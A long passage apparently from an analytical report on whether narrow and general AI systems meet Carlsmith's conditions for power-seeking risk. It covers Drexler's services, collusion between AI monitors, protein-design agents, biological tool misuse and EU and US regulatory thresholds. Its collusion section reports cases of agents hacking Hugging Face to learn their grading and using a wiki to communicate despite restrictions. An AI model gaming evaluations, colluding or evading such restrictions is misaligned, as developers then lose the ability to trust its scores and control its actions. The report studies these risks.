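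They support this with scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors, but the executives earned three times as much. The figures suggest that people don't choose leaders mainly for their intelligence, although the executives still scored well above the average man. They are much weaker evidence of how a leader far outside the human range would perform.

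Chess gives one reason to doubt that help from a machine will always keep people competitive. Hikaru Nakamura lost to Stockfish in 2014 even in the games where an older engine assisted him. A stronger assistant might have changed the result, but it is unclear what Nakamura would have added. In high-frequency trading, people can't take part in the individual decisions.

Grace sees other possible advantages for agents over people with tools. Some abilities may not exist in tool form, and an agent can consider the final goal at every step. Switching between a person and a tool also takes time, though she thinks this matters little for large decisions, just as the time it takes to get out a calculator matters little when buying a house. She therefore expects people with tools to remain competitive at large one-off tasks, such as advanced science, and agents to do better when situations change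 quickly.

She also recognises a limit to her argument about Alice and Bob. AI systems can read much of what humanity has written, and they may coordinate better than people. Carlsmith adds that AI systems could form their own organisations and develop their own technology. Human organisations depend on human abilities, and companies will be tempted to remove people from a process once those people become its slowest part.

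Defenders could also use AI. Barak and Edelman suggest that short-term AI tools could help people write far more software with mathematically proven security, which would protect against both human attackers and AI systems. Bengio and colleagues reply that defenders with equally capable AI may still be at a disadvantage when attack is easier than defence. If a hostile system secretly released a contagious and lethal virus, the defenders' AI might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take months or years.

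## What changes when narrow skills are combined

The four kinds of narrow system all lack breadth and a model of power, but developers can supply both. They can connect existing systems, so that one program calls a chess engine for chess and a structure predictor for proteins, or they can train a single model in many fields. Connected specialists keep separate world models, however many there are, while a single model can use what it learned in one field when it works in another. Some research systems of 2026 mix the two approaches, with a general model running specialist tools.

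### Three specialists and a script

A small company could run Stockfish, AlphaFold and a profitable trading algorithm on rented computers, and an engineer could link them with a fixed script. Every evening the script would send AlphaFold a list of proteins and save the predictions. Every morning it would start the trading algorithm, and every afternoon it would enter Stockfish in an online engine tournament. On Fridays it would pay the computer rental bill from the trading account.

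The linked system has no more strategic awareness than its parts. Stockfish still models only the board, AlphaFold only molecules, and the trading algorithm only prices, orders and holdings. Trading profits pay to keep the computers running, but none of the three models represents that fact. The engineer knew it and added the Friday payment to the script. The script makes the payment without predicting what would happen if it didn't. If the account is empty one Friday, the payment fails and the computers shut down while AlphaFold is halfway through its list.

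Now suppose the engineer replaces the script with a better coordinator, meaning whatever decides which narrow system to use, when, and for what purpose. The new coordinator is a budget optimiser that predicts what each system would earn with more computing time and divides the time accordingly. It plans, and its model includes money and computing power, so it might cut AlphaFold's share to keep the trading algorithm running through a good week. But its model doesn't include the company's owners, so it couldn't work out that they were about to stop the trading.

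A language-model agent would be a very different coordinator. It is a general model running in a loop that lets it read files, run programs and send messages. If the engineer tells it to raise money for medical research, it can read the rental contract, notice that the bill is due, have the trading algorithm sell enough shares to cover it, and write to the computer company to ask for more time. It can also answer Carlsmith's rough test questions about having more computing power and being switched off. Whether it would ever use the answers against its owners depends on the model. The three specialists haven't changed, so any strategic awareness in the new arrangement comes from the coordinator.

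Some specialists would help the agent much more than others. Trading profits would help with almost any plan, while AlphaFold would help only if the agent could get people or machines to run experiments. Stockfish would add very little, because the agent can't turn a business problem into a chess position. Giving one program access to many superhuman skills doesn't make it superhuman in general.

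A coordinator that detects mistakes can make a long chain of tools much more reliable. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each tool gets its step right 95 percent of the time. A script that passes every result along has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of completing the project correctly. If the coordinator detects each failed step and repeats it once, the chance of success rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75 percent per step and about 98 percent for the whole project. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that failures are visible and independent. A predictor that wrongly leaves a molecule in a destroyed binding site may well make the same error on the second attempt.

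### Planning by parts that don't plan

In the company with three specialists, a single component does the strategic planning, but several components could share that work. Under Carlsmith's definition, many interacting systems can together make up an agentic planner even if none of them is one alone. His example is automating a chief executive's planning with several modules.

One module might propose strategies, a second might predict how each would affect sales and costs, and a third might score the predictions. A simple program could then send the instructions for the highest-scoring strategy to the company's departments. The first module has no goal, the second makes no choices, and the third only turns descriptions into numbers, but the combined system plans, because it predicts the results of different actions and acts on the best one. If the second module's model covers competitors,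 regulators and the board's power to cancel the project, the combined system is also strategically aware.

Stockfish works similarly on a tiny scale. Neither the part that lists legal moves nor the part that scores positions plans ahead, but the search that joins them does. An inspector who tested the chief executive's modules one at a time could therefore approve them all and miss what they do together.

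Still, this arrangement makes oversight easier, because people can read the proposed strategies and their predicted results as they pass between the modules. The company can also require a person's approval before any instructions go out. A single network that did all of this internally would offer no such place to intervene. But the company would be tempted to drop the approval step if it slowed things down, and a forecaster that left out an important consequence would also mislead the person approving the plan.

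Carlsmith sees the benefits of specialisation as one reason an automated economy might rely mostly on systems that don't plan strategically. He adds that this leaves open how much planning and strategic awareness specialised systems might show when combined.

### Drexler's services and Branwen's agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made the fullest case for building advanced AI out of separate pieces. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Enough services could together do nearly everything people want from AI, including developing new services.

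Drexler argues that AI development already works this way. Researchers automate their own work one task at a time, so progress could become very fast without any program that rewrites itself. By the time anyone could build a single superintelligent agent, AI services would already provide most of what people might want from it. He also thinks Omohundro's arguments about self-protection apply to agents with open-ended goals, but not to systems optimised to finish a bounded job. Broadly capable systems could still exist, but they would coordinate narrower ones.

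Drexler accepts that people could use advanced services to build general agents, but he claims they don't need them. The weak point in his argument is the word "bounded", which covers both managing a warehouse for an afternoon and managing a company's supply chain for five years. The longer task leaves plenty of room for a system to benefit from money, influence and staying switched on. The chief executive's modules raise a further difficulty, since each of them could be a service in Drexler's sense.

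The independent writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. His first reason is economic. A tool that recommends actions has to wait for a person to approve them, so a company that lets its system act will usually be faster and cheaper than one that doesn't.

Branwen's other reason is that he thinks agents will also be better at learning and reasoning, because both involve choosing what to do. A system can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, which calculation to try next, and when to consult a database or another program. Suppose a hospital has a million unlabelled scans and enough money for doctors to label a thousand. A program that picks the scans whose labels it predicts with the least confidence will probably learn more than one given a thousand at random. Branwen would count picking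 the scans as acting, so a developer who rules out every kind of agency also loses a good deal of accuracy.

That argument is convincing about performance but less so about danger. AlphaZero constantly chooses which move to examine next, and these choices make it much stronger, but they all concern positions on a board. A program can have a lot of agency over its own calculations without modeling the people around it. The economic argument is more worrying, since a company that wants a system to replace a manager needs one that understands the manager's world.

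Branwen predicted what companies would build more accurately than Drexler did. The leading AI companies now sell general models that work as agents. But these agents often get their best results by calling specialist programs, much as Drexler expected broad systems to do.

### Collusion between systems

Dividing work among several AI systems is safer partly because one system can check another. Bengio and colleagues warn that systems with their own goals might collude instead, and dividing the work would then offer much less protection than it seems to.

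Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same action only 1 percent of the time. If the second monitor is a copy of the first with the same blind spots, the figure stays close to 10 percent. If both monitors cooperate with the system they are supposed to check, they could let almost any harmful action through.

Bengio and colleagues would therefore have their proposed Scientist AI do the checking, because it would have no goal that collusion could serve. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause various kinds of harm, and people would set the level of risk at which it blocked the action. This depends on building a capable predictor with no hidden goals, and much of their research plan is about how to do that.

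Drexler is more optimistic, arguing that developers can easily prevent question-answering systems from colluding by making collusion difficult and unstable. They can use systems with different designs and training, give them different information, withhold lasting memory of earlier exchanges, and reward each one for exposing the others' mistakes. These precautions are sensible, but companies have a financial reason to do nearly the opposite. Running many copies of one model is cheaper, and letting them share files and memory is more convenient.

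Collusion doesn't always need much intelligence. The simulated traders that Dou and colleagues studied kept their profits high without exchanging any messages.

Agents built on general models have since behaved in ways that look more deliberate. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other OpenAI agents used an old wiki website to communicate with each other, despite restrictions meant to prevent this.

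The wiki case comes close to what Bengio and colleagues fear, because separate agents found a channel that their developers hadn't given them. It is weaker evidence that linked specialist systems would collude. AlphaFold has no goal and outputs only predicted structures, so a chess engine would have no reason or way to collude with it. Narrow systems become vulnerable to collusion when they have goals, a way to exchange messages, and enough knowledge of each other to use it.

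### Language models that run protein tools

In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Kyle Swanson and colleagues had general language models use specialist tools to design nanobodies, small fragments of antibodies, against recent variants of the virus that causes Covid-19. They then tested the designs in the laboratory.

The researchers created the Virtual Lab's "team" by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o different instructions for different roles, including a principal investigator, an immunologist, a computational biologist, a machine learning specialist and a critic. These agents held "meetings" by reading and answering each other's text. They decided to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones, chose the software, and wrote much of the code to run it.

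They settled on three specialist programs. ESM, a language model for proteins, estimated how plausible each mutation was. A version of AlphaFold for groups of proteins predicted how the mutated nanobody would sit against the virus's spike protein. Rosetta, an older modelling program, estimated the binding energy, which is lower for tighter binding. The agents ranked the candidates with a weighted score:

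score = 0.2 × ESM plausibility + 0.5 × AlphaFold's confidence at the contact surface − 0.3 × Rosetta's binding energy

For example, a candidate with a plausibility of 2, a confidence of 80 and an energy of −50 scores 0.4 + 40 + 15 = 55.4. One with a plausibility of 5, a confidence of 70 and an energy of −60 scores 1 + 35 + 18 = 54. The first ranks higher because of its AlphaFold confidence, even though Rosetta predicts that the second binds more tightly. The coordinator set the weights by judging how far to trust each tool.

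The Virtual Lab produced 92 designs, 23 from each starting nanobody. When people made them, more than 90 percent were soluble proteins that cells could produce. Two showed better binding to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original spike protein. People wrote only about 1 percent of the words in the project's discussions, but they set the problem and did all the laboratory work. Two improved binders out of 92 is a modest result, and without a comparison to a human team using the same tools, it is hard to tell how much the agents' choices contributed. The experiment is better evidence that a general model, even one as weak by today's standards as GPT-4o, can connect specialist programs into a working research process.

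Newer models have done much better at a harder version of the task. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, reports that Claude models designed binders from scratch, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target, and succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes the totals from Adaptyv, the company that tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27 percent.

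Horsman (2026) points out in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude ran specialist models that protein designers already used, rather than working out the physics of proteins itself, and that Anthropic was open about this. Horsman considers the coordination the real advance because it lets people who aren't protein designers use these tools. He also notes that the prompt contained about 30,000 tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word) on which tools to use, how they fail, and which scores to trust. A good part of Claude's skill as coordinator therefore came from the people who wrote those instructions.

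The work was also expensive. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) gives the limit as $10,000 of computing per target. Anthropic then had an internal general-purpose model rewrite the code of more than 30 open-source biology models. In just under four weeks, it made them about four times as fast on average, which a fixed script linking the same tools could not have done. If running such models accounted for the whole cost, the same search would now need about $2,500 per target.

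### One learning method, many narrow systems

People easily confuse training one system in many fields with using one method to train many systems. Carlsmith complains that the usual contrast between narrow AI and artificial general intelligence blurs the difference between a system's ability to learn tasks and its ability to perform them. AlphaZero's method of self-play and search can train systems for a surprising range of tasks, including some that don't look like games.

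Matrix multiplication is an example. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, simulations and neural networks. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7² = 49 multiplications, compared with 4³ = 64 by the school method.

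In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (2022), Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind turned the search for ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications into a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern corresponding to one multiplication, and the player tries to reduce the block to zeros in as few moves as possible. Their program, AlphaTensor, adapted AlphaZero's method to this game and found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1.

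DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, applies the method to proofs. A position is the list of statements that remain to be proved in the formal language Lean, a move is a step of the proof, and Lean checks whether each step is valid. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and another DeepMind system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, much longer than the contestants had.

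Each of these programs is narrow once trained. AlphaTensor can't prove theorems, for example, and AlphaProof can't play chess. AlphaProof is closer to being general because it started from a pretrained language model, but it still only produces proof steps in Lean. Using the same method many times would produce many narrow programs, and someone would still have to provide a way to coordinate them.

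### One model trained in many fields

Unlike a narrow system, a large language model uses the same network for biology, mathematics, programming and conversation. In the past it was usually much worse than a specialist in any one field, but several results from late 2026 have changed that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November, reports that GPT-6 models can design proteins through reasoning and ordinary code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes one project involving a receptor on immune cells. The model first suggested how the new protein and the receptor might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction.

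In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes of small binders. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets.

| Project | Role of the general model | Designs tested | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
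| Virtual Lab | Chose and ran specialist tools to modify known nanobodies | 92 | 2 with better binding to recent variants |
| Claude | Ran specialist tools to design binders from scratch | 1,320 | 354 bound (27%) |
| GPT-6.2 | Designed the shapes of the binders itself; specialist models supplied sequences and helped choose candidates | 322 | 35 bound (10.9%) |

The projects had different targets, budgets and goals, so their success rates can't be used to rank the models. The rates are also hard to compare with the 19 percent success rate that 凤凰网科技 quotes from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Still, it is remarkable that a general model came within a factor of two of RFdiffusion's published rate on the hardest part of the task RFdiffusion was built for.

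GPT-6 models were more successful at rewriting sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, and 128 of 182 versions bound to their targets. In a similar test on fragments of five antibody drugs, 179 of 272 versions still bound to theirs. OpenAI's newest internal model also beat RFdiffusion on MotifBench, which tests whether a program can build a protein around a required feature. The model met the standard with 43.7 percent of its designs, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. That comparison used only computer predictions of structure, which can be wrong for unusual proteins.

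The mathematical results are stronger evidence of superhuman ability. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2×2 matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, they are:

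determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of an n×n matrix are both sums of n! products (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), but only the determinant has minus signs. With n = 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find the determinant with a few thousand operations. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. A computer has checked versions of both proofs in Lean.

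Comparing the models with humans is much easier here than it was for AlphaFold, because some of the world's best theorists had worked on the problem for more than forty years without a proof. The theorem itself brings little direct power. People had already posed the question and recognised its importance, so the models automated only one part of mathematical research, finding the proof, which people had been unable to do.

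Cryptography is much closer to the tasks on Carlsmith's list. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and haven't named the algorithms or published their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid, and that it concerns algorithms now in use.

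Because the methods are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the work the models did by themselves or how useful the weaknesses would be to an attacker. Even so, general models contributed to a discovery that governments treat as a security matter, which no chess engine or structure predictor has come close to doing. An undisclosed advantage in this field could be very valuable.

### Language models at the chessboard

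Chess is an odd exception to this progress. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings on Kaggle's Game Arena in February. Language models play each other there, so a high rating shows that a model is better than other language models. It isn't comparable with Magnus Carlsen's rating from games against people, or with Stockfish's on an engine list.

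Sai Kolasani and colleagues tried to connect the scales in *LLM CHESS* (2025) by having language models play an engine with adjustable strength, whose settings correspond roughly to Chess.com ratings. OpenAI's o3 reached about 758 on that scale, the level of a casual player. This was well over 2,000 points below Stockfish's rating on the engine list, too large a gap for any plausible adjustment between the scales to close. But o3 dates from early 2025, so its rating is a poor guide to how well GPT-6.2 or the latest Claude models would play.

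Kelly explains that the chess engine Stockfish relies on fast calculation, while a language model uses pattern recognition to narrow the choice to a few moves, more as a person does. A general model can therefore contribute to major mathematical discoveries and still be mediocre at chess, which a free phone program plays better than any human.

A general model's own weakness at chess also matters less than it may seem, because a model with access to a computer can run Stockfish. Some of the models in the Palisade experiment did this. If no engine were available, a current model could probably write a decent one. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. A system that can use and write software can therefore often make up for a narrow skill it lacks.

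### General models and Carlsmith's three conditions

On advanced capability, general models outperform the best humans at some tasks that grant power. Some of the clearest evidence comes from hacking. According to OpenAI, experts found that GPT-6 Astra, without its usual safeguards, could exploit previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in hardened web browsers. It could also create exploits that gave it higher privileges on hardened operating systems. These are most of the abilities of the imagined hacking program that could find a flaw and break in. Choosing a target and staying hidden for months may be harder.

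It is less certain whether the models can "~fully automate" a whole power-granting task, as Carlsmith's standard requires. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR made that judgement half a year ago, before the November proofs.

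General models meet the planning condition when they work as agents. For example, hacking a website to learn how an evaluation works takes a series of steps that make sense only because of what they lead to. One can predict such behaviour fairly well by asking what would raise the agents' scores. A language model that writes a single answer may not be planning, so the same model could meet the condition in one product but not in another.

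Most general models can also answer Carlsmith's test questions about computing power and shutdown as well as an educated person can. The harder part of strategic awareness is using that knowledge to choose actions. The agents on the wiki seem to have understood that their developers had restricted them, and they found a way round the restriction. But their aim was a better test score, and nothing in Kapoor and Narayanan's account suggests that they were seeking lasting control of anything, let alone planning to hold power over people.

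General models therefore meet two of the three conditions at least some of the time, and are close to the third or arguably past it. This makes it important to know why they haven't caused a catastrophe, which METR has looked at for one company.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to July. One of its main claims is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to cause harm unnoticed. It lists the possibility of underestimating these capabilities as a limitation. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

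*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

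Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as fairly lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

If METR is right, these models were safe for a different reason than a chess engine is. Stockfish would have no way to represent its off switch even on a computer a thousand times as fast. A general model that is safe because it isn't capable enough becomes less safe as it improves, unless something else improves with it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues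 reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

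## Human misuse of narrow systems and how laws treat them

A chess engine or a structure predictor has no plans involving people, but the person using it may. Carlsmith's three conditions are advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness, and they describe only the AI system. A system with just the first could still enable a catastrophe if people supplied the other two. This matters to lawmakers deciding whether rules for powerful AI should cover narrow systems.

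### When people supply the planning

A modified version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment illustrates the argument. In the original, an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips works out that people are in its way and made of useful material, and converts them into paperclips along with everything else. That system has all three of Carlsmith's properties. In the modified version, the system is superb at optimising production but makes no strategic plans and doesn't understand power. A person who wants to take over breaks the project into steps the system can carry out, makes the strategic decisions, hides the system from anyone who might interfere, and deploys it wherever it adds most to their own power. If this works, everyone else permanently loses control of the future.

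The example leaves out how the system would help with the takeover. A machine that is only good at making paperclips wouldn't be much help. For the takeover to be plausible, the system has to excel at a task that gives its user power, such as hacking or weapons research.

Stuxnet is a more realistic precedent, although it wasn't an AI system. This computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It carried out the sabotage without supervision, but people had chosen the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning the operation.

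As a matter of definition, the example seems to support Carlsmith's account, because the person and the system together have all three properties and he already allows several interacting parts to make up one planner. But where the planning happens still matters in practice. Governments can use police, access controls and treaties against people, while nobody yet knows how to reliably stop a capable AI system from forming harmful plans. People who direct a system also have to send it instructions, pay for its computers and talk to each other, which leaves traces that planning inside a neural network might not. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems, at most six if each needs ten minutes of human decisions an hour.

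The first two differences are good reasons to treat misuse as a separate problem. The third makes misuse less dangerous than autonomous power-seeking, at least while the limit lasts. A language-model coordinator could remove that limit by making most of the decisions, so that the person supplies only the goal.

Another part of the argument is that advanced capability may arrive well before planning and strategic awareness, so misuse could become catastrophic first. This looks less convincing for general models than it once did, because the agents of 2026 already plan and can reason about power. It remains plausible for narrow systems, which can become much better at their tasks without gaining the ability to plan or strategic awareness.

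Research on making AI systems share human values will not solve misuse by itself, although some people expect it to. It may help with general models that can refuse harmful requests, but a system that faithfully does what its user wants will also serve a malicious user, and a structure predictor has no values to correct.

Sceptics also object that this is just the old problem of dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Defenders of the argument answer that advanced AI covers many fields at once, costs almost nothing to copy and keeps improving. A narrow system doesn't cover many fields, so it would have to be dangerous through a single one, and biology worries researchers most.

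### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are AI programs that predict or generate biological molecules and sequences. They include structure predictors such as AlphaFold, programs that design new proteins, and models trained on whole genomes. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how models that speed up work on drugs and vaccines could also help someone develop a new pathogen or get around existing countermeasures.

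In 2023, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished the risks of biological design tools from those of language models. A language model could help many more people do what experts can already do. The danger from design tools involves fewer people, but these tools could help experts do something nobody has done before, and the worst outcome could be more severe.

In 2025 RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a Global Risk Index of AI-enabled biological tools. They identified more than 1,000 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. They placed 13 of the 57, or 23 percent, in the group of most concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and run them. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index covers a tool's capability for misuse, maturity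 and availability, but doesn't name the tools that reached the final assessment.

Leaving out the names avoids giving malicious users a list of tools to seek out, but it also prevents most outsiders from checking the ratings. The ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could contribute, not evidence that anyone has caused harm with one. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor to the index. The ratings seem to need regular updates, since one from 2025 may already be too low for a tool that has improved or become easier to use.

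### The safeguards that developers chose

Most developers of biological tools have added no safeguards. The research group Epoch AI looked at 375 biological models and found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent of them.

Developers of some of the best-known biological models have limited misuse by leaving viral data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. EvolutionaryScale removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3. A model should perform badly on material it has never encountered. This protects best against users who have neither the missing data nor the skill to train a model further. A better-equipped user may be able to restore some of the lost ability once the model's weights are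 public.

DeepMind instead restricted access to AlphaFold 3. It first offered the model only through a website with limits on its use, and later released the code but gave the weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a general framework for managed access, in which developers would assess a tool's risk, offer different levels of access and verify that users have a legitimate purpose.

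Managed access can harm scientists in poorer institutions, who use open tools to do research that they otherwise couldn't. For most structure predictors, this harm would probably outweigh the benefit. Managed access is easier to justify for the few tools that raise the most concern, but it can't restrict copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Laboratory skill and materials

A digital design harms nobody until someone makes it, which requires materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) describes how even state weapons programmes struggled to pass practical knowledge between teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s apparently injured no one.

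Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of finding a workable design and a 5 percent chance of completing everything after that. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent. A perfect design tool would raise this only to 5 percent, because the group would still have to do the laboratory work. But that is five times the original risk, so the remaining barriers don't make the tool harmless.

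The practical barrier may also be falling. In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. About 5 percent of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7 percent of those with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the language-model group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial suggests that hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, but it used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

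*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that general models could already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons. It calls for benchmarks that follow the steps of a whole project. These would be a better test than exam questions about biology. But even if a model gives good guidance, a novice may not be able to follow it, and the Active Site trial measured whether novices could.

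Getting materials is another obstacle to misuse. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that the screening software missed some proteins that AI tools had redesigned. Suppliers updated the software before the team published, though it still missed a few. Screening is useful, but it has to keep up with the design tools.

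General models could also make the specialist tools easier to operate, as Claude did for protein design. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies founded, considers general models and biological tools together and describes the tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. Automated laboratories could eventually take over some of the physical work.

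### Misusing a chess engine

A chess engine gives a malicious user almost no help in doing harm. The user can cheat in tournaments, win some prize money and perhaps ruin another player's reputation. Better chess never becomes a more serious threat, so no amount of human planning can make Stockfish dangerous.

Trading programs fall between the two. Navinder Sarao used an automated program to place large futures orders that he intended to cancel, which misled other traders about how many people wanted to sell. He did this on several days, including the day of the 2010 Flash Crash, and pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. The program did not need to understand deception, because Sarao supplied the intent to deceive. His scheme did real harm, but exchange records and the limits of what false orders can do in a market constrained it.

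If misuse is the main concern, what a narrow system's task contributes to a harmful plan matters much more than whether the system has goals. Exempting the chess engine Stockfish would be right, but a law that exempts every narrow system would also exempt biological design tools, which could be a serious mistake.

### The European test for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Providers must document these models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

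European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this definition into a rough test with two parts. Developers must have trained the model with more than 10²³ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. The model must also be able to generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as:

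operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model with a billion weights reaches the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which tends to make them useful for many tasks.

In one of the Commission's own examples, a model trained specifically to play chess or video games is out of scope even though its training used 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. It generates none of the listed kinds of output and performs only a narrow set of tasks. A speech transcription model of the same size meets both parts of the rough test, because it exceeds the threshold and produces text, but the Commission exempts it too if transcription is all it does well. Conversely, a model below the threshold can count as general-purpose if its abilities are unusually broad.

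The European test therefore mainly measures breadth, using computing power and type of output as convenient proxies. It doesn't test agency, so the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would probably count as general-purpose despite having no goals.

The AI Act sets a second threshold within this category, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

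Neither route covers a narrow model, regardless of how much computation it used or how dangerous its subject is. A genome model that could help design pathogens would probably fall outside these rules, since the Commission also exempts models trained only to simulate physical systems. The Act regulates some narrow systems by their use, in areas such as hiring and medical devices, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include protein design. For misuse, this is the most serious gap in the European approach. But the guidelines aren't legally binding, they require a case-by-case assessment, and other laws already cover biological weapons.

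### The US threshold for biological models

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set a lower reporting threshold for specialised biological models than for general ones. It required companies to tell the federal government about the training, security and safety testing of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

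This test combined computing power with domain, and either part could give a misleading result. ESM3's largest version took about 10²⁴ operations, which would have put it over the threshold, although a protein model can be large without being especially useful for causing harm. A smaller model trained on carefully chosen dangerous sequences could have stayed below it. AlphaFold 2 shows how much a specialist model can achieve with little computation. It used roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations, about a thirtieth of the limit, and learned from structures as well as sequences.

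These errors mattered less than they would have in a ban, because the order required only reporting. An unnecessary report meant some paperwork for a company. Missing a model was worse, but the government could have used the reports to adjust the threshold until President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

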